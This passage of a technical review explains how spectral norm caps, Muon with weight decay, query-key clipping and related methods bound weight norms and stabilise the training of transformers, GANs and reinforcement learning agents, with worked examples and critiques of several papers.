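Spectral normalisation usually estimates the norm by power iteration, which approaches it from below, so the true norm can exceed its cap. In their largest experiments, Newhouse and colleagues used two rounds of power iteration, and the norms exceeded their cap by about 10%.

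Capping leaves the smaller singular values unchanged, but computing all the singular values at every step would be slow, so Newhouse and colleagues use polynomials instead. If W = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, then WWᵀW = UΣ³Vᵀ, so W − αWWᵀW changes each singular value σ to σ − ασ³ without computing the decomposition. Their "soft cap" applies x − αx³ to each singular value and then x + αx³ to the result. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.499, while a singular value of 2 becomes 1.37. They prove that, with Muon, a suitable α at each step keeps the norm below a chosen limit.

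Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, favour weights close to orthogonal, which avoid the vanishing gradients that norm caps can cause. Since making a matrix exactly orthogonal is expensive, Prach and Lampert multiply each column i of a matrix P by

dᵢ = 1/√(Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)

This guarantees a norm of at most 1. Let M = PᵀP, let D be the diagonal matrix of the dᵢ, and let w = Dv for a vector v of length 1. Since 2|wᵢwⱼ| ≤ wᵢ² + wⱼ²,

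‖PDv‖² = Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ ≤ Σᵢ (Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|) wᵢ² = Σᵢ vᵢ² = 1

The earlier matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) stretches some vectors by 1.62. Its two factors are 0.71 and 0.58, and the new norm is exactly 1. The guarantee needs no iterative estimate. If the columns of P are perpendicular, the result is an orthogonal matrix. Prach and Lampert found that training moves the weights towards this case.

### Why Muon makes weight decay a strict limit

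Muon takes the running average of the gradients, UΣVᵀ, and uses UVᵀ as its update, so every nonzero singular value becomes 1. If O is the update, a step with learning rate η and weight decay λ gives

new W = (1 − ηλ)W − ηO, where ‖O‖ ≤ 1

By the triangle inequality, as long as ηλ is at most 1,

‖new W‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖W‖ + η

Subtracting 1/λ from both sides gives

‖new W‖ − 1/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ)(‖W‖ − 1/λ)

A norm that starts at or below 1/λ therefore never exceeds it, and if it starts higher, the excess shrinks by at least a fraction ηλ at every step. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate η of 0.02, the limit is 10 and any excess halves within about 350 steps. The learning rate affects how quickly the norm approaches the limit, but not the limit itself. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) gives this proof and shows that Muon with weight decay in effect minimises the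 loss subject to this limit.

If the updates have norm up to b, the limit becomes b/λ. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes multiplying Muon's updates by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's larger dimension to match the size of Adam's. For a matrix whose larger dimension is 4,096, b is then 12.8, and the limit at λ = 0.1 rises from 10 to 128.

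Even a limit of 10 can still allow instability in attention, because the product of the query and key Lipschitz constants can reach 100. In the earlier example of a head with 64-entry keys and tokens of length 27.7, this allows attention logits of up to 9,600.

The same argument works in any norm that limits the updates. Adam limits each entry of its update, so weight decay limits the entries of the weight matrix instead of its spectral norm. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if a full-batch AdamW run converges, then under mild conditions every weight ends between −1/λ and 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix could have every entry equal to 10 and therefore a spectral norm of 10,240, compared with Muon's limit of 10 for the same matrix.

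Newhouse and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW in 2,400 small runs, using image classifiers and transformers trained on Shakespeare. With weight decay or spectral normalisation, Muon reached lower losses at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. The researchers suggest that the strict limit on Muon's updates may be the reason, but Muon may simply have optimised these networks better.

### Adversarial networks and reinforcement learning

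Spectral normalisation first became popular in generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator learns from gradients that pass back through the discriminator to its input, so the discriminator's input Lipschitz constant limits how large those gradients can be.

In *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) divided each of the discriminator's weight matrices by its estimated spectral norm. Training then worked at learning rates and momentum settings that made earlier methods fail. In *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs*, Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2021) showed that the method bounds the gradients with respect to the discriminator's weights, so they can't explode. They argued that it also counteracts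 vanishing gradients by keeping the variance of the weights close to that of a standard initialisation.

Some reinforcement learning agents have a similar structure, in which an actor chooses actions, a critic estimates their value, and the actor learns from gradients that pass through the critic. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, found that replacing the usual small networks with large modern ones made training unstable. They traced the instability to the gradients through the critic and largely fixed it with spectral normalisation.

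Gogianu and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn to play Atari games. Normalising a single layer raised a fairly simple agent to the level of a much more elaborate one, even though limiting one layer cannot bound the whole network's Lipschitz constant. The researchers also recovered most of the benefit by changing only the size of the weight updates, so much of the improvement probably came from the effect on optimisation. Dividing a matrix by its norm cancels its scale, so it affects the gradient in the same way as a normalisation layer.

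### Transformers without the usual safeguards

Newhouse and colleagues ran the most direct test in language models. They started from a fast training program for a 145-million-parameter NanoGPT and removed layer normalisation, query-key normalisation and the function that limits the output logits. They used the lopsided residual average, 1/d attention scaling and caps on weight norms described earlier, and measured the norms with RMS vector sizes.

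The table shows the main results. LipsFormer is their adaptation of the earlier image transformer to text.

| Model | Tokens (billions) | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program, with safeguards | 0.7 | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| No safeguards, no cap | 0.7 | none | diverged | – |
| Cap of 1, spectral normalisation | 0.7 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Cap of 8, soft cap | 0.7 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
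| Cap of 8, exact-style cap | 0.7 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Cap of 8, spectral normalisation | 0.7 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| Cap of 16, spectral normalisation | 2.8 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer, no cap | 0.7 | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |

The capped and uncapped models without safeguards had the same architecture, so the cap evidently prevented divergence. A lower learning rate might also have kept the uncapped model from diverging. The linear layers used 8-bit arithmetic, so numerical range may have contributed too.

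A small bound reduced accuracy, and even with a cap of 16, matching the original took four times as many tokens. Accuracy did not suffer on an easier task. A three-block transformer with a bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues note that the baseline may not have been well tuned.

Furuya and colleagues prove that their transformers, which are 1-Lipschitz in the query, can approximate any function that meets the same kind of Lipschitz limits, so the architecture is no more restrictive than the limits themselves. But the theorem doesn't show that training will find a good approximation, or that a function so insensitive to its input can predict internet text, where changing one word can completely change which word should come next.

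### Can the bound explain the stability?

The most accurate capped model trained stably, but its Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ cannot explain why. A bound that large would allow gradients far beyond 3.4 × 10³⁸, the largest number that BF16 can store, and would guarantee safety only for learning rates that are practically zero.

Newhouse and colleagues reply that the bound is probably loose, and their method of calculating it shows how loose it can be. The token vectors start with an RMS size of at most 1. With every matrix at the cap of 16, a feed-forward block can enlarge its input by a factor of up to 16²/1.1289, or 227, and an attention block by up to 256. Each residual connection gives its block a weight of 1/24, so the activations can grow at most 10.4-fold at a feed-forward block and 11.6-fold at an attention block. Over 24 connections this allows an RMS size of about 10²⁵, but the largest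 entry in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. The bound for each attention block multiplies two of these inflated limits together, so the final bound is much larger still.

The network's real sensitivity may therefore be modest, and the cap may stabilise training by keeping it low. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because Newhouse and colleagues did not measure Jacobians during training. The calculated bound also poorly predicts the activations they did measure. Between the soft cap of 8 and the cap of 16, the bound rose by 154 orders of magnitude while the largest activation fell from 292 to 160.

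Limited weight norms and small activations explain stable training more directly than a limited Lipschitz constant does. Without normalisation layers, nothing else prevents larger weights from producing larger activations, which in turn produce larger attention logits and weight gradients. LipsFormer trained without a cap on its weight norms, but it is only a partial exception because it normalises its queries, keys and values. Its weight decay of 0.1, combined with Muon, should also have kept its weight norms to about 10.

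Some architectures can train stably with large activations. The original program trained well with an activation of 148,480, more than twice the FP16 limit, because its normalisation layers rescaled the activations before each block used them.

### Query-key clipping

In very large models, engineers have mostly limited the part that tends to fail instead of the whole network. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a language model with one trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Its optimiser, MuonClip, adds query-key clipping to Muon. If the largest attention logit S in a head exceeds a threshold τ, the method multiplies that head's query and key matrices by

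√(τ/S)

each. The logits contain the product of the two matrices, so on the same inputs the largest would fall to τ. With a threshold of 100 and a largest logit of 400, both matrices are halved. Kimi's web page gives a more general rule, which can divide the reduction unequally between queries and keys.

Kimi K2, which used clipping to limit its attention logits, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the model's report, adds that the logits later settled into a stable range and the clipping was no longer triggered. One successful run can't show what would have happened without clipping, but the result fits the smaller experiments in which limiting attention logits prevented divergence.

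Clipping the logits makes attention less sensitive to its inputs, but doesn't give it a fixed Lipschitz constant. In the earlier example with tokens 0, 100 and −100, the largest logit is 10,000 and the derivative of the first output is 6,667. Clipping the logits to 100 lowers that derivative to 67. Clipping doesn't limit the value matrices or the feed-forward blocks, and it acts only on logits that have already appeared in training.

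Clipping can also go wrong when several query heads share one key matrix. Motif Technologies found in preliminary experiments that clipping repeatedly shrank the shared key weights faster than training could restore them, until they approached zero. For example, if eight heads each multiplied the same key matrix by 0.9, one step would reduce it to 43% of its size. The company's final method accounts for this sharing when dividing the reduction between queries and keys.

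No single threshold for attention logits suits every model. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports attention logits of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model that works normally. Between 26 and 28 of its heads exceeded Kimi's threshold of 100. Clipping was unnecessary during fine-tuning because the largest logit stayed within 1% of its starting value.

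### Limiting every matrix at larger scale

Muon limits the size of each update, but the weights can still grow over many steps. In a preliminary draft, *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, Li (2026) suggests why they may grow faster than under plain gradient descent. Plain gradient descent takes smaller steps as a normalised matrix grows, because the gradient shrinks, whereas Muon discards the gradient's size and keeps taking steps of the same length. The argument assumes that the loss doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, which is only approximately true in real networks.

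*Musec* (2026) reports such growth in a medium-sized NanoGPT model trained at a high learning rate. Spectral norms reached 300 to 400 under Muon. By the inequality above, updates of norm 1 could produce norms that large only if weight decay was below about 0.003. Query-key clipping partly controlled the norms of the query and key matrices but left those of the other matrices large. Clipping the singular values of the updates kept all the norms below 10.

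*Muown* (2026) provides evidence that growth in the spectral norms of weight matrices can cause divergence. In a 500-million-parameter model, the spectral norm of each matrix rose together with the length of its longest row. Holding the row lengths at their initial values stopped the steady growth and prevented a divergence that occurred with ordinary Muon at a learning rate of 0.004.

Xie and colleagues went further and held the spectral norm of every hidden weight matrix constant throughout training. Their Spectral Sphere Optimizer computes an update that leaves the norm approximately unchanged, then rescales the matrix to remove the remaining error. The network can still learn because each matrix's other singular values and all its singular vectors can change.

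Tests of the new method used a 1.7-billion-parameter model, an 8-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and a 200-layer network. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, some activations grew about 100 times larger under AdamW than under the new method. The new method also needed 19% fewer steps to reach AdamW's final loss, compared with 12% fewer for ordinary Muon. In the 200-layer network, AdamW had frequent loss spikes, while the new method had the most stable training and the lowest loss.

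Part of the advantage over AdamW comes from Muon's update. The effect of the weight limit is clearer in a simpler variant that uses Muon's update and only rescales the weights. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, this variant raised the average benchmark score from 55.3 to 56.2 and took about 1% more time per step than Muon. That model kept its normalisation layers and query-key normalisation, so the experiment shows that fixed norms can help alongside these safeguards, but not that they can replace them.

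### The "Lipschitz-Optimizer"

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present the Lipschitz-Optimizer in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. The method combines AdamW with a penalty on large weights, a cap on singular values and a projection towards the initial weights. They used it to fine-tune Llama 3.2 3B on altered English, such as sentences with shuffled or reversed words.

The Lipschitz-Optimizer reached in 200 steps what AdamW needed 500 steps to achieve, and lowered perplexity by 4% to 7%. But in the same paper, AdamW did better on partly reversed text, with a perplexity of 4.49 compared with 5.11 for the Lipschitz-Optimizer. The comparison may therefore come from shorter training runs, in which case the benefit could be faster learning rather than a better final model. The tests also don't separate the effect of the singular-value cap from the effects of the other parts of the method.

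The theory behind the method contains an error about residual connections. According to its main lemma, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' norms, and residual connections do not increase this bound. But if every weight matrix in the residual branches were zero, the lemma would give a bound of 0, while the network would pass its input through unchanged and so have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

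Jia and colleagues use "stability" mainly to mean how little the model's performance drops when the language is altered. They report no diverging runs with either optimiser, and no measurements of gradients or Lipschitz constants, so their results don't show whether the method prevents unstable training.
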